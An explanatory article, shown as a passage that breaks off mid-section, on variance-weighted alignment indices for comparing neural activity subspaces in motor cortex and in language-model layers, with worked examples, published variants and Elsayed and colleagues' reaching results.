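# Variance-weighted alignment indices: comparing activity subspaces in brains and in artificial networks

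## Population activity, subspaces and captured variance

Neuroscientists use variance-weighted alignment indices to compare two sets of activity patterns in one population of neurons. Patterns from a single task, or a single stage of a task, are usually concentrated in a few of the directions open to the population. An alignment index is the share of the variation in one set that falls within the main directions of the other, divided by the largest share that the same number of directions could capture. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, used one to compare activity in the motor cortex of two monkeys before and during a reach. The same calculation applies with little change to artificial neural networks, where the activity patterns are lists of numbers inside each layer.

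### From recordings to a data matrix

Suppose an experimenter records 100 neurons at once and counts each neuron's spikes (its brief electrical pulses) in successive 100-millisecond windows. The 100 counts from each window, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, which holds the activity values of all units at one moment or for one input. The vector is a point in a space with 100 axes, one per neuron. Wu and Pillow (2025) also allow calcium fluorescence or brain-imaging signals as entries in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial on communication subspaces (the few directions of one brain area's activity that predict another area's). Stacking the vectors from T windows, one per row, gives a data matrix X with T rows and 100 columns.

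A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. This list is also an activation vector, with the layer's coordinates in place of neurons. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) fed 483 sentences to Llama 3, an openly downloadable model from Meta, and kept the vector at the last token of each sentence. For each language they tested, the vectors from one layer formed a matrix with 483 rows and 4,096 columns. Its rows correspond to sentences instead of time windows, and every formula below works on either kind of matrix.

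Electrodes record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain area, while a researcher can read every coordinate of a network layer. Neural recordings also contain noise that varies from trial to trial. In both fields, researchers can present only a sample of the possible inputs.

Before any comparison, analysts usually subtract each column's mean, so that the matrix holds departures from average activity. Elsayed and colleagues first averaged each neuron's firing over repeated trials, then divided it by that neuron's firing range plus a constant so that strongly firing neurons would not dominate. At every time point, they then subtracted the mean over all eight reach directions, leaving only the differences between reaches. (They also put neurons in rows and pairings of reach and time point in columns, which changes only the notation.) Processing steps like these determine which variation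 the later numbers describe.

### Covariance and principal components

The covariance matrix is a table of how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. For a centred data matrix X with T rows it is

C = XᵀX / T

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each unit. An entry off the diagonal is positive when two units tend to rise together, and negative when one rises as the other falls.

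The examples from here on use three imaginary neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so their activity mostly rises and falls together. Neuron 3 has a variance of 2 and varies independently of both. The total variance, the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal, is 12.

Principal components are the orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) directions along which the data vary most, in order of variance. Mathematically they are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions uᵢ that satisfy

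C uᵢ = λᵢ uᵢ, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on

and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the data along its component. In the example, the first component is the direction in which neurons 1 and 2 rise and fall together, with a variance of 9. The second is neuron 3's own axis, with a variance of 2. The third, with a variance of 1, is the direction in which neuron 1 rises while neuron 2 falls. No single neuron has a variance above 5, yet three quarters of all the variation runs along one line through the space. Real recordings are lopsided in the same way: according to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity*, most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of neurons fits into far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, across many brain areas and tasks.

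How many dimensions is that? Counting the nonzero eigenvalues is a poor answer, because noise makes nearly all of them slightly positive. The usual substitute is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Data that vary equally along five directions and along no others have a participation ratio of exactly 5. Adding a sixth direction with a tiny variance would raise the strict count to 6 but barely change the ratio. For the three neurons, the ratio is 144/86, or about 1.7. Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier work that if the participation ratio is 10, the first ten components typically hold 70–80% of the variance.

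The ratio has a weakness with small samples. Chun and colleagues show that a value computed in the ordinary way from T inputs and N sampled units comes out too low, roughly according to

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/T + 1/N + 1/PR(true)

when all the quantities are large and the rows and columns of the data are of similar overall size. By this formula a population with 50 real dimensions would appear to have only 25 when an experimenter samples 100 of its neurons with 100 stimuli. They derive a corrected estimator that averages only over distinct inputs and distinct units, and on simulated data with 50 true dimensions it recovers the right number across a wide range of sample sizes. Dimension counts from small data sets without such a correction deserve some suspicion.

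### Subspaces and variance captured

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions in activation space. With k perpendicular directions of length 1 as the columns of a matrix D, it consists of every vector of the form

D a, where a is any list of k numbers.

One direction spans a line through the origin, and two span a plane. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), a study of recordings from alert rats, illustrates this with three simulated neurons whose joint spike counts could fall anywhere in a three-dimensional space but mostly lie on one plane.

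Projection replaces an activation vector x with the nearest point in the subspace:

x′ = D Dᵀ x

The part of x that was perpendicular to the subspace disappears. If the data hardly varied in the discarded directions, little is lost. Variance captured puts a number on this. It is the part of a data set's variance that remains after projection, and as a share of the total it is

variance captured = tr(DᵀCD) / tr(C)

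where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. DᵀCD is simply the covariance matrix of the projected data, with k rows and k columns instead of N. No choice of k directions can do better than the first k principal components, which capture λ₁ + … + λₖ out of the total. In the three-neuron example the first component alone captures 9/12 of the variance, and the plane of the first two captures 11/12.

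The formula allows D and C to come from different data, and any comparison that weights directions by variance depends on this. For example, an experimenter can take D from activity before a movement and C from activity during it.

### Principal angles

An older way to compare two subspaces leaves the data out. Principal angles are the successive smallest angles between them. The definition in *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) goes one angle at a time: find the vector in the first subspace and the vector in the second that lie closest together, and record the angle between them; then repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to those already found, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Each shared direction contributes an angle of 0°, and the subspaces are fully orthogonal exactly when every angle is 90°. In practice nobody searches. If the columns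 of D and E are perpendicular unit directions spanning the two subspaces, then

cos θᵢ = the i-th singular value of DᵀE

as *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (2012) states. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions, and standard software computes them in one step.

*Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* reduced motor-cortex activity in each of several tasks to a 12-dimensional subspace and computed the 12 principal angles between the subspaces for every pair of tasks.

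The angles fully describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. They depend on the two subspaces alone, and how the data spread out inside them has no effect. The three neurons show what this leaves out. Three planes are available from their three principal components, and each of them captures a different share of the same data:

| Plane spanned by | Principal angles with the plane of components 1 and 2 | Variance captured |
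|---|---|---|
| components 1 and 2 | 0°, 0° | 11/12 (92%) |
| components 1 and 3 | 0°, 90° | 10/12 (83%) |
| components 2 and 3 | 0°, 90° | 3/12 (25%) |

Each of the lower two planes shares one direction with the top plane and is perpendicular to it in the other, so both make the same angles with it. But only one of them contains the direction in which the activity of neurons 1 and 2 rises and falls together, which accounts for nearly all the variance.

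When data vary along a single line, the angle θ between a subspace and that line determines how much variance the subspace captures. The share is cos²θ, so a subspace at 60° captures a quarter of the variance. When data vary by unequal amounts in several directions, as neural population activity normally does, angles alone no longer determine the captured variance.

### The residual stream and concept subspaces

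Most current language models are transformers. A transformer gives every token of its input a starting vector and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token, partly by drawing in information from other tokens (the step called attention) and partly by transforming each token's vector on its own. It then adds the update to what was already there:

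vector after layer l = vector before layer l + update from layer l

The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. It has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so a token's vectors after an early layer and after a late one lie in the same space, much as recordings of the same neurons at two moments do. The spread of activity within that space still changes with depth. Chun and colleagues found that in Llama 3 the participation ratio rises towards the middle layers and then falls.

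Researchers often look for the directions in these vectors that carry a particular concept. A single direction may be enough for a yes-or-no property, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that day of the week, which has seven values in a cycle, takes up more than one. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and plotted the activity that each group accounted for. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one group placed the seven days in calendar order around a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. They found a similar circle in another model, Mistral 7B. The concept subspace of a multi-valued concept like this one is made up of the directions in a network's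 activations along which the concept varies.

Researchers who already know the concept can find a subspace more directly. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", filled each with all seven days, and averaged the residual-stream vectors for each day, which cancels much of what is specific to a single sentence. Once their common average is subtracted, the seven mean vectors can span at most six of the thousands of available dimensions, and the circle needs two.

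The principal components of a network's activity depend on the inputs as well as the network, so the leading components need not span a given concept's subspace. Gupta and colleagues also ran prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" through a version of Llama 3, with 22 clock hours and seven days. The first principal component of the resulting vectors mostly followed the hour, while the weekday circle lay in the plane of the second and third. That plane captured only 0.2% of the variation among the hourly averages, and the main clock-time axis was at 88° to it. If every prompt had used the same hour, there would have been no reason to expect a clock-time direction to come first.

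The choice of inputs, and of what to subtract, matters more with ordinary text. In 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, Gupta and colleagues found that vectors for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not far short of the 0.90 between neighbouring days. When they made seven versions of each excerpt, one per day, and subtracted the mean of their seven vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding words, which shifted the vectors for all seven days together. A covariance matrix computed without the subtraction would have mixed this shift with the variation between days.

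Researchers disagree about whether the model represents points between the days. Engels and colleagues interpret the circle as a continuous representation of time, with early morning shifted towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but found it small, no larger than the effect of a phrase like "very rainy", and concluded that the model represents seven separate states. The circle spans the same plane under either interpretation, so that subspace can be measured without resolving the disagreement.

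A researcher may have two sets of activity to compare, such as motor-cortex activity before and during a reach, or the vectors for the weekdays in two layers of a language model. Each set has its own covariance matrix and leading components. The researcher can then ask how much of the activity in one set lies along the other's leading components.

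## The alignment index, step by step

Call the two data sets A and B, and let B supply the k main directions. The alignment index of Elsayed and colleagues is then

alignment index = tr(DᵀCD) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)

C is the covariance matrix of A, and λ₁ to λₖ are its k largest eigenvalues. The columns of D are the first k principal components of B. In the reaching study, A was activity before a reach, B was activity during it, and k was 10. One monkey had 127 recorded neurons, so C was 127 × 127 and D was 127 × 10.

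To compute the index, an analyst finds the covariance matrix of each data set and forms D from the k eigenvectors of B's matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If C is A's covariance matrix, the trace of DᵀCD is A's variance after projection onto B's subspace. The index is this trace divided by the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of C. B's eigenvalues only determine which directions go into D, so a direction with 60% of B's variance gets the same weight as one with 2% if both are included.

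The notation for the denominator varies between papers. Elsayed and colleagues use the singular values of C, which for a covariance matrix are the same as its eigenvalues. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021), a modelling study of how brain circuits prepare movements, uses σᵢ² for the variance along the i-th component, which is also the i-th eigenvalue.

### Why the index lies between 0 and 1

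The eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on of C are mutually perpendicular and together span the whole activation space. C is therefore a sum with one term per eigenvector, λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, and the numerator splits in the same way:

tr(DᵀCD) = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λ_N w_N, where wᵢ = ‖Dᵀuᵢ‖²

N is the number of units. The weight wᵢ is the squared length of uᵢ's projection onto B's subspace, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between uᵢ and that subspace. The weight is 1 when uᵢ lies inside the subspace and 0 when uᵢ is perpendicular to it.

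Neither the eigenvalues nor the weights can be negative, so the index cannot fall below 0. No weight exceeds 1 and the weights add up to k, so the numerator is largest when the k largest eigenvalues have weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The numerator then equals the denominator, so the index cannot exceed 1.

The same reasoning shows that the lowest possible index is usually above 0. The k-dimensional subspace that captures the least of A's variance is spanned by the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues. For the three imaginary neurons, whose components had variances of 9, 2 and 1, the lowest possible index with k = 2 is 3/11, or 0.27. The index can be 0 only if A has at least k directions with no variance. Noise adds a little variance in almost every direction of a real recording, so measured values stay above 0 even when the activity is as separate as possible.

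### The link to principal angles

In one special case the index depends on nothing but the principal angles. Suppose A has the same variance v along k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U, and none anywhere else. Then C = vUUᵀ, and the numerator is v times the sum of the squared entries of DᵀU. For any matrix, that sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, and the singular values of DᵀU are the cosines of the principal angles. The numerator is therefore v(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ). The denominator is kv, and v cancels:

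alignment index = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

When A's variance is spread evenly over k directions and absent elsewhere, the alignment index equals the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, so weighting by variance gives no information beyond the angles themselves.

Uneven variance changes the result. Let A have variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 on four perpendicular axes, and let k be 2. A's top two components are axes 1 and 2, so the denominator is 9 + 1 = 10.

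| B's subspace | Principal angles with A's top two components | Mean squared cosine | A's variance captured | Alignment index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axes 1 and 2 | 0°, 0° | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| axes 1 and 3 | 0°, 90° | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 |
| axes 2 and 3 | 0°, 90° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| axes 3 and 4 | 90°, 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows have identical angles, but their index values differ ninefold. Smaller tilts can also give different index values for the same angles. If the first axis of the plane of axes 1 and 2 is turned 45° towards axis 3, the index drops to 0.55, because half of the larger variance is lost. Turning the second axis by 45° instead lowers the index only to 0.95, although the principal angles are 0° and 45° in both cases.

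Principal angles and the index can also disagree because the index's numerator counts all of A's variance in B's subspace, including variance outside A's top k components. Suppose A has variances of 5, 4, 3 and 3 along four axes, k = 2, and B's subspace consists of axes 3 and 4. Both principal angles with A's leading plane are 90°, yet B's subspace holds 6 units of A's variance, or 40% of the total. The best plane holds 9 units, so the index is 0.67. This can happen whenever A's variance falls off slowly from one component to the next. It makes sense to compute both measures, as *Multi-area activity in mouse motor cortex* (2026) does with a principal angle and a ten-component alignment index on the same recordings.

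### The index depends on direction

Exchanging A and B usually changes the result. In this example, A still has variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0, and B has variances of 1, 0, 9 and 0 on the same four axes. B's top two components are axes 3 and 1, which capture 9 of A's 10 units of variance, so the index is 0.9. In the other direction, A's top two components are axes 1 and 2, which capture only 1 of B's 10 units, so the index is 0.1.

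Both numbers are correct, because nearly all of A's activity runs along a direction that B uses only slightly, and most of B's activity runs along a direction that A never uses. More generally, if A uses only some of B's directions, B's components can capture all of A's activity, but A's components capture only part of B's.

A paper that reports an alignment index should therefore state the direction of the comparison, and the formula is a safer guide to that direction than the text. For example, *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* describes the index in its text as the share of movement variance that the preparatory components capture. But its formula takes C from preparatory activity and D from movement activity, which gives the share of preparatory variance that the movement components capture. Elsayed and colleagues also made this second comparison.

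### What values of 1 and 0 leave open

An index of 1 means that B's subspace captures as much of A's variance as any k-dimensional subspace could. This guarantees that B's subspace is the same as the one spanned by A's top k components only if A's k-th eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next, as it usually is. Suppose A has variances of 5, 3, 3 and 0 along axes 1 to 4, k = 2, and B's subspace is spanned by axes 1 and 3. B's subspace captures 8 units of variance, which is the maximum, so the index is 1. But A's second component could be axis 2, axis 3 or any direction between them, and if the software returns axis 2, the two subspaces have a principal angle of 90°.

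Exact ties above zero are rare in real data, but near-ties have almost the same effect. If A's variances are 9, 1, 0.99 and 0, the plane of axes 1 and 3 scores 0.999, even though axis 3 is perpendicular to A's leading plane.

Ties at zero variance are a greater practical danger. Seven weekday averages span at most six dimensions after their common mean is subtracted. Setting k = 10 would therefore give at least four components with no variance, and the software would choose their directions arbitrarily. If the weekday averages were B, those directions could capture some of A's variance by chance. For such data, k should not exceed the number of dimensions in which the data vary.

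Even when the subspaces coincide, the patterns inside them may be arranged differently. Elsayed and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical neurons and six conditions. The six points lie along the same line in both periods, but in a different order. The index would be 1, because a covariance matrix does not show which condition produced which pattern. For the same reason, two sets of activity can be related even when the index is near 0. In motor cortex, Elsayed and colleagues found that patterns in one subspace can predict patterns in a perpendicular one.

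### Changes that leave the index alone, and changes that do not

Multiplying all of A's activity by a constant s multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by s², so the ratio stays the same. Multiplying all of B's activity by a constant doesn't change its principal components. The index can therefore compare weak activity with strong activity, as long as the difference in strength is an overall scaling.

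Adding the same fixed pattern to every activation vector in a data set also has no effect on the index, because the covariance matrix describes departures from the mean. Two sets of activity can therefore be far apart in activation space and still have an index of 1. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded roughly a thousand neurons in the motor cortex of each of two monkeys. The monkeys pressed on an immovable handle to steer a Pac-Man icon along a scrolling path of dots, and each path required a different pattern of force. The researchers also needed to know where in the space the activity for each path was centred, so they measured the distances between the average positions in a separate analysis.

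Rotating both data sets in the same way doesn't change the index either. If R is the rotation, C becomes RCRᵀ and D becomes RD, so the rotations cancel in the numerator, and the eigenvalues in the denominator stay the same. The index can therefore be computed using any set of perpendicular axes, and the neurons can be listed in any order, as long as both data sets use the same one.

Rotating only one data set can change the index greatly. In the four-axis example, swapping axes 1 and 2 in B alone changes its variances to 0, 1, 9 and 0. B's activity keeps its shape, but its components now capture 1 unit of A's variance instead of 9, and the index falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Both data sets must therefore come from the same units. Recordings from two animals contain different neurons and have no common axes, so the formula cannot be applied to them directly.

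Rescaling a single unit can also change the index. Suppose each of the four axes is one neuron, and divide neuron 1's activity by 3 in both data sets. A now has variances of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and B has variances of 1/9, 0, 9 and 0. B's top two components are still axes 3 and 1, but they now capture only half of A's variance. The index falls from 0.9 to 0.5, even though only neuron 1's units of measurement have changed.

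### Variants in published work

Several studies have altered the formula, and their values are not always comparable with those of Elsayed and colleagues. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) studied four people with spinal cord injuries who moved a computer cursor through electrodes implanted in their motor cortex. It compared activity while the cursor was approaching its target with activity while the cursor was moving away. Because the index is not symmetrical, the study computed it in both directions with ten components and took the mean. This was a reasonable choice because neither kind of activity was a natural reference for the other, but averaging loses information. The values of 0.9 and 0.1 in the worked example average to 0.5, the same result as for two data sets with an index of 0.5 in each direction.

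Amematsro and colleagues used both the symmetric and asymmetric forms of the index. To compare whole conditions, they averaged the two directions and corrected for trial-to-trial noise. They also slid a 500-millisecond window through one condition and measured how much of the activity in each window fell within the components of another whole condition. They left this version asymmetric because it compares a brief window of one condition with the full course of another.

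Another version of the index divides by A's total variance. In *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, Boucher, Wang and colleagues (2023) recorded 996 units (single neurons and small mixtures of neurons) in the premotor cortex of two monkeys as they judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. The researchers averaged the firing rates twice, grouping trials first by how quickly the monkey responded and then by whether its previous answers had been right. The top six components of the data grouped by previous outcome captured about 77% of the total variance in the data grouped by response time.

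With this denominator, the index is a share of all the variance, but it can reach 1 only if A has no variance outside its own top k components. The top six components of Boucher and colleagues' data captured about 90% of the variance, so their index could not have exceeded about 0.9. The original formula would have given roughly 0.86 (0.77 divided by 0.9) instead of 0.77. The gap would be wider for higher-dimensional data. If a data set's top six components held only half its variance, this version of the index could not exceed 0.5.

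*Largely shared neural codes for biological and nonbiological observed movements* (Albertini, Lanzilotto and colleagues, 2021) uses the same alignment index, with k = 2, but calls it "residual variance". In statistics that phrase usually means the variance a model fails to explain, which here would be one minus the captured share. In their formula, it means the variance remaining after projection, divided by what A's own components capture. They used the index to compare premotor activity while monkeys grasped an object, watched a person grasp it, or watched a metal cylinder slide towards it. Since the monkeys grasped three different objects, they averaged the index over every pair of objects across two tasks.

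The data sets do not have to come from separate periods of time. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026) applies the original ten-component formula to activity patterns for two agents in a task, with D from the patterns for the participant and C from those for the prey the participant had chosen. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026) compares waking with non-REM sleep, using a cross-validated version of the index whose values can exceed 1.

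### Choosing k

In the worked example, the index depends on k. A has variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0, and B has variances of 1, 0, 9 and 0. With k = 1, B's only component is axis 3, on which A has no variance, so the index is 0. With k = 2 it is 0.9. With k = 3 it is either 0.9 or 1, depending on which of B's two zero-variance axes the software returns as the third component. With k = 4 it is 1 because the subspace is the entire space. The index does not always rise with k. If B's first component had been axis 1 and its second axis 3, the index would have fallen from 1 at k = 1 to 0.9 at k = 2.

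Amematsro and colleagues also warn against extreme values of k. If k equals the number of neurons, every index is 1. If k = 1, the index may be low because the two conditions have different leading directions, even if they share many others. They report that the index typically changes little between these extremes.

Amematsro and colleagues used k = 15 for motor cortex. They argued that motor cortex uses different dimensions for different kinds of control, so low alignment would support them. The opposing view is that it works within about 10 to 12 dimensions and uses the same ones for different movements. The team chose a k larger than 12 so that they would be less likely to miss shared dimensions and report low alignment by mistake. They also recorded from motor units, each of which is a motor neuron in the spinal cord together with the muscle fibres it drives. They expected high alignment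 there, so they used k = 5 to avoid overstating it.

Using k = 15 for one population and k = 5 for the other could have produced the difference between them, so the researchers tried other settings. They set k to 3% of the number of recorded neurons, about 30 for motor cortex and 3 for the motor units, and the results were nearly identical. They also drew many random samples of motor-cortex neurons, each as small as the motor-unit population, and used k = 3 for both. Alignment remained far lower in motor cortex. This last check is the most convincing because neither k nor the number of units can explain the gap.

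The two populations differ greatly in dimensionality. Four principal components captured 90% of the variance in the motor units, while more than 75 components were needed for motor cortex. Fifteen components are generous under the low-dimensional view, but they leave out a good deal of the cortical activity during this task.

Other studies choose the number of components from the data. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* takes as many as are needed to capture 80% of the preparatory variance. This rule can select a very small k when one direction dominates. In the worked example, A's first component holds 90% of the variance, so the rule would set k = 1 and the index would be 0 instead of 0.9. A small fixed k carries the same risk. Albertini and colleagues' two components typically held a little over 60% of the variance, and *Frontal and parietal planning signals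 encode adapted motor commands* (2025), a study of learning to control a brain–computer interface, uses four. Gontier and colleagues checked that values other than ten gave similar results, and such a check is more useful than any particular rule for choosing k.

### What preprocessing does to the index

The index changes when single units are rescaled, so it matters how an analyst scales the neurons beforehand. Amematsro and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical neurons, one firing at between 10 and 100 spikes per second and the other at between 10 and 30. The first has more than 20 times the variance of the second, and without scaling, a few neurons like it would determine the principal components. Giving every neuron the same variance would prevent this, but quiet neurons, which tend to have noisier estimates, would then count as much as the rest.

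Soft normalisation divides each neuron's firing rate by its range plus a constant, which Elsayed and colleagues and Amematsro and colleagues both set to 5 spikes per second. The constant hardly affects a neuron with a large range, but it keeps a neuron with a range of 1 or 2 from being scaled up to match it. The two hypothetical neurons now have ranges of 0.95 and 0.80, so the first has about 1.4 times the variance of the second. Amematsro and colleagues give a factor of about two, but their published numbers match a slightly different rule, division by the maximum rate plus 5, which Albertini and colleagues and *Multi-area activity in mouse motor cortex* also use.

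The choice of constant may not matter much. *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex* (2020) reports similar results from its subspace analyses with constants of 0, 10 and 15 instead of 5. Boucher and colleagues used a milder correction, dividing each unit's centred activity by the square root of its 99th percentile. If two neurons have the same firing pattern but one has four times the range, this rule reduces its variance from sixteen times the other's to four times.

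Whatever the rule, each neuron needs the same divisor in both data sets. Albertini and colleagues used each neuron's maximum across all conditions and tasks. Scaling the two data sets separately would erase some of the differences that the index is supposed to measure. In the worked example, scaling every active neuron to a variance of 1 within each data set would make the variances 1, 1, 0, 0 in A and 1, 0, 1, 0 in B. The index would then be 0.5 in both directions, instead of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other.

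Subtracting the mean across conditions can have an even larger effect on the index. Suppose that in both data sets, firing rises and falls in the same way in every condition, along axis 4, with a variance of 90. A then has variances of 9, 1, 0 and 90, and B has variances of 1, 0, 9 and 90. A's top two components are axes 4 and 1, which capture 91 units of B's variance. The most any two components could capture is 99, so the index is 0.92. Subtracting the mean across conditions at each time point removes the shared signal, and the index returns to 0.1.

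Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. Elsayed and colleagues subtracted the rise and fall in activity that all conditions share, whereas *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex* subtracts only each neuron's average over time, which leaves the shared rise and fall in the data. Albertini and colleagues used a separate data matrix for each object, containing a single averaged time course, so all the variance in their index comes from change over time rather than differences between conditions. They used the same formula as Elsayed and colleagues, but a value of 0.3 would mean different things in the two studies.

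Some analysts remove one particular direction instead. Before comparing waking and sleep, the study of V1 regressed out the direction in which the activity of all neurons rises and falls together. Otherwise, a general change in firing rate could have accounted for one of the k dimensions of both subspaces and made them look more alike than they were.

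## What the index showed in motor cortex

Many neurons in motor cortex are active both while a monkey waits to reach and while it reaches. Elsayed and colleagues wanted to know how the same population can both prepare and produce a movement. In their task, a monkey touched the centre of a screen and a target appeared in one of eight places around it, 130 mm away. The monkey then had to wait up to a second for a go cue before reaching. The team recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other, from primary motor cortex and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex, and analysed the trials with delays longer than 450 ms.

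They compared two 300 ms windows. The preparatory window opened 150 ms after the target appeared, and the movement window opened 50 ms before the hand moved, roughly when muscle activity starts to change. Single neurons rarely fired most for the same reach direction in both windows, so, contrary to some early models, preparatory activity could not simply be a weaker version of movement activity.

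### Three possible structures

Elsayed and colleagues set out three ways in which a population could produce such confusing neurons.

- **Independent.** Preparation and movement occupy perpendicular subspaces, and the pattern in one has no relation to the pattern in the other.
- **Overlapping.** Both use largely the same subspace, although the patterns inside it may change. In the eye-movement system, for example, activity before a movement is a weaker form of the activity during it.
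- **Orthogonal but linked.** The subspaces are perpendicular, but the preparatory pattern for a reach predicts its movement pattern.

All three can make a single neuron's preferred direction change in seemingly arbitrary ways, so telling them apart requires looking at the whole population. A high alignment index points to the overlapping structure. A low index is consistent with either of the other two, and distinguishing between those requires a separate test of whether one pattern predicts the other.

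### Nearly perpendicular subspaces

The team first looked at pairs of neurons. Two neurons that responded alike to the eight reaches during preparation mostly did not respond alike during movement. The pairs' correlations during preparation accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their correlations during movement (R² of 0.11 and 0.09 in the two monkeys).

Two separate groups of neurons, one for preparing and one for moving, would also have produced this result. Elsayed and colleagues therefore scored each neuron by how much more strongly it distinguished the reaches in one window than in the other. The scores clustered around zero, with no sign of two groups. Neurons with strong activity in only one window were rare, and the same neurons contributed to both preparation and movement in different combinations.

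With ten components per window, the alignment index was close to zero in both monkeys. It was also lower than the index for random sets of ten dimensions from the space the neural activity occupied over the whole task (P < 0.001). This makes the finding more surprising, because if preparation feeds into movement, one might expect more overlap than chance would give. The team found the same in older recordings that included curved reaches and many more conditions.

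Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, also found an index far below the random value in other recordings from macaque motor cortex. They explain it through the neurons' preferred directions, which were moderately correlated across the two windows (r = 0.4). A correlation of this size can leave the subspaces almost perpendicular because the index depends on squared cosines. In the distribution they fitted to the data, the cosine of the change in a neuron's preferred direction averages 1/3. Suppose a large population had this distribution, and every neuron's firing followed a cosine curve of the same height around its preferred direction. Both principal angles between the preparatory and movement planes would then have a cosine of 1/3, and the index would be 1/9, or about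 0.11. In the recordings, neurons also differed in how strongly direction affected their firing. When the researchers removed those differences from their network model, the overlap increased.

### Fitting both subspaces at once

The ten preparatory components and the ten movement components were nearly perpendicular, but not exactly. To separate the two kinds of activity cleanly, Elsayed and colleagues also looked for two subspaces that were exactly perpendicular. Let the columns of P be the directions of the preparatory subspace and those of M the directions of the movement subspace. The method chooses both together to maximise

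½ [ tr(PᵀC₁P) / (λ₁ + … + λₚ) + tr(MᵀC₂M) / (μ₁ + … + μₘ) ], with PᵀM = 0

C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the preparatory and movement windows, the λs and μs are their largest eigenvalues, and p and m are the numbers of directions. Each fraction has the same form as the alignment index. Without the denominators, the stronger movement activity would dominate the fit. Finding one subspace by principal component analysis and then looking for the other in what remained would favour whichever subspace came first.

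The team used two preparatory dimensions, which captured 68% and 70% of the preparatory variance in the two monkeys, and four movement dimensions, which captured 66% and 73% of the movement variance.

The formula forces the preparatory and movement subspaces to be perpendicular even if the two kinds of activity overlap, but with overlap, both subspaces would have been active in both windows. In the recordings, each was active almost exclusively in its own window. After the target appeared, activity for the eight reaches spread apart in the preparatory subspace, while activity in the movement subspace barely changed. Between the go cue and the start of the movement, the preparatory differences collapsed and the movement subspace became active.

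### The test for a link

A linear map from one subspace to the other provided the test for a link. For each reach direction, Elsayed and colleagues took the two preparatory coordinates 450 ms after the target appeared and the four movement coordinates 100 ms after the hand started moving. They then fitted

x_move ≈ W x_prep

where W is a table of four rows and two columns, the same for all eight reaches. The fit reached an R² of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Some of this comes free with so few reaches. After subtraction of the mean there are seven independent differences among eight directions, so two unrelated predictors would account for about 2/7 of the variance, or 0.29, on average. The measured values are far higher. The map also predicted reaches that the team had left out of the fit, and did so better than maps fitted to shuffled data (P < 0.001).

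In this "orthogonal but linked" structure, the index is low, but preparatory and movement activity carry related information. A decoder trained to read a variable such as reach direction from the preparatory dimensions may therefore fail during movement, even though other dimensions still encode that variable.

A high R² in the link test shows that preparatory and movement activity share information about the reach, but it doesn't show that preparation sets up the movement. If both followed the sine and cosine of reach direction, a linear map would connect them perfectly, even if each received the direction from a separate source and neither influenced the other. Some support for the claim that preparation sets up the movement comes from the timing of the handover and from experiments that disrupt premotor activity. When researchers disrupted this activity during the delay, monkeys lost the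 faster reaction that a delay normally gives them.

### Models that overlapped, and later ones that did not

Elsayed and colleagues computed the same index for four published models of motor cortex. One was a coding model, in which each unit's firing is a weighted sum of movement variables such as hand position and velocity. Another was a pattern generator, an oscillator whose starting state is set by preparation. The other two were recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back onto one another. One had separate excitatory and inhibitory units, and the other was trained to reproduce recorded muscle activity under a penalty that favoured smooth dynamics. This was an early use of the index on artificial activations, and the calculation needed no changes.

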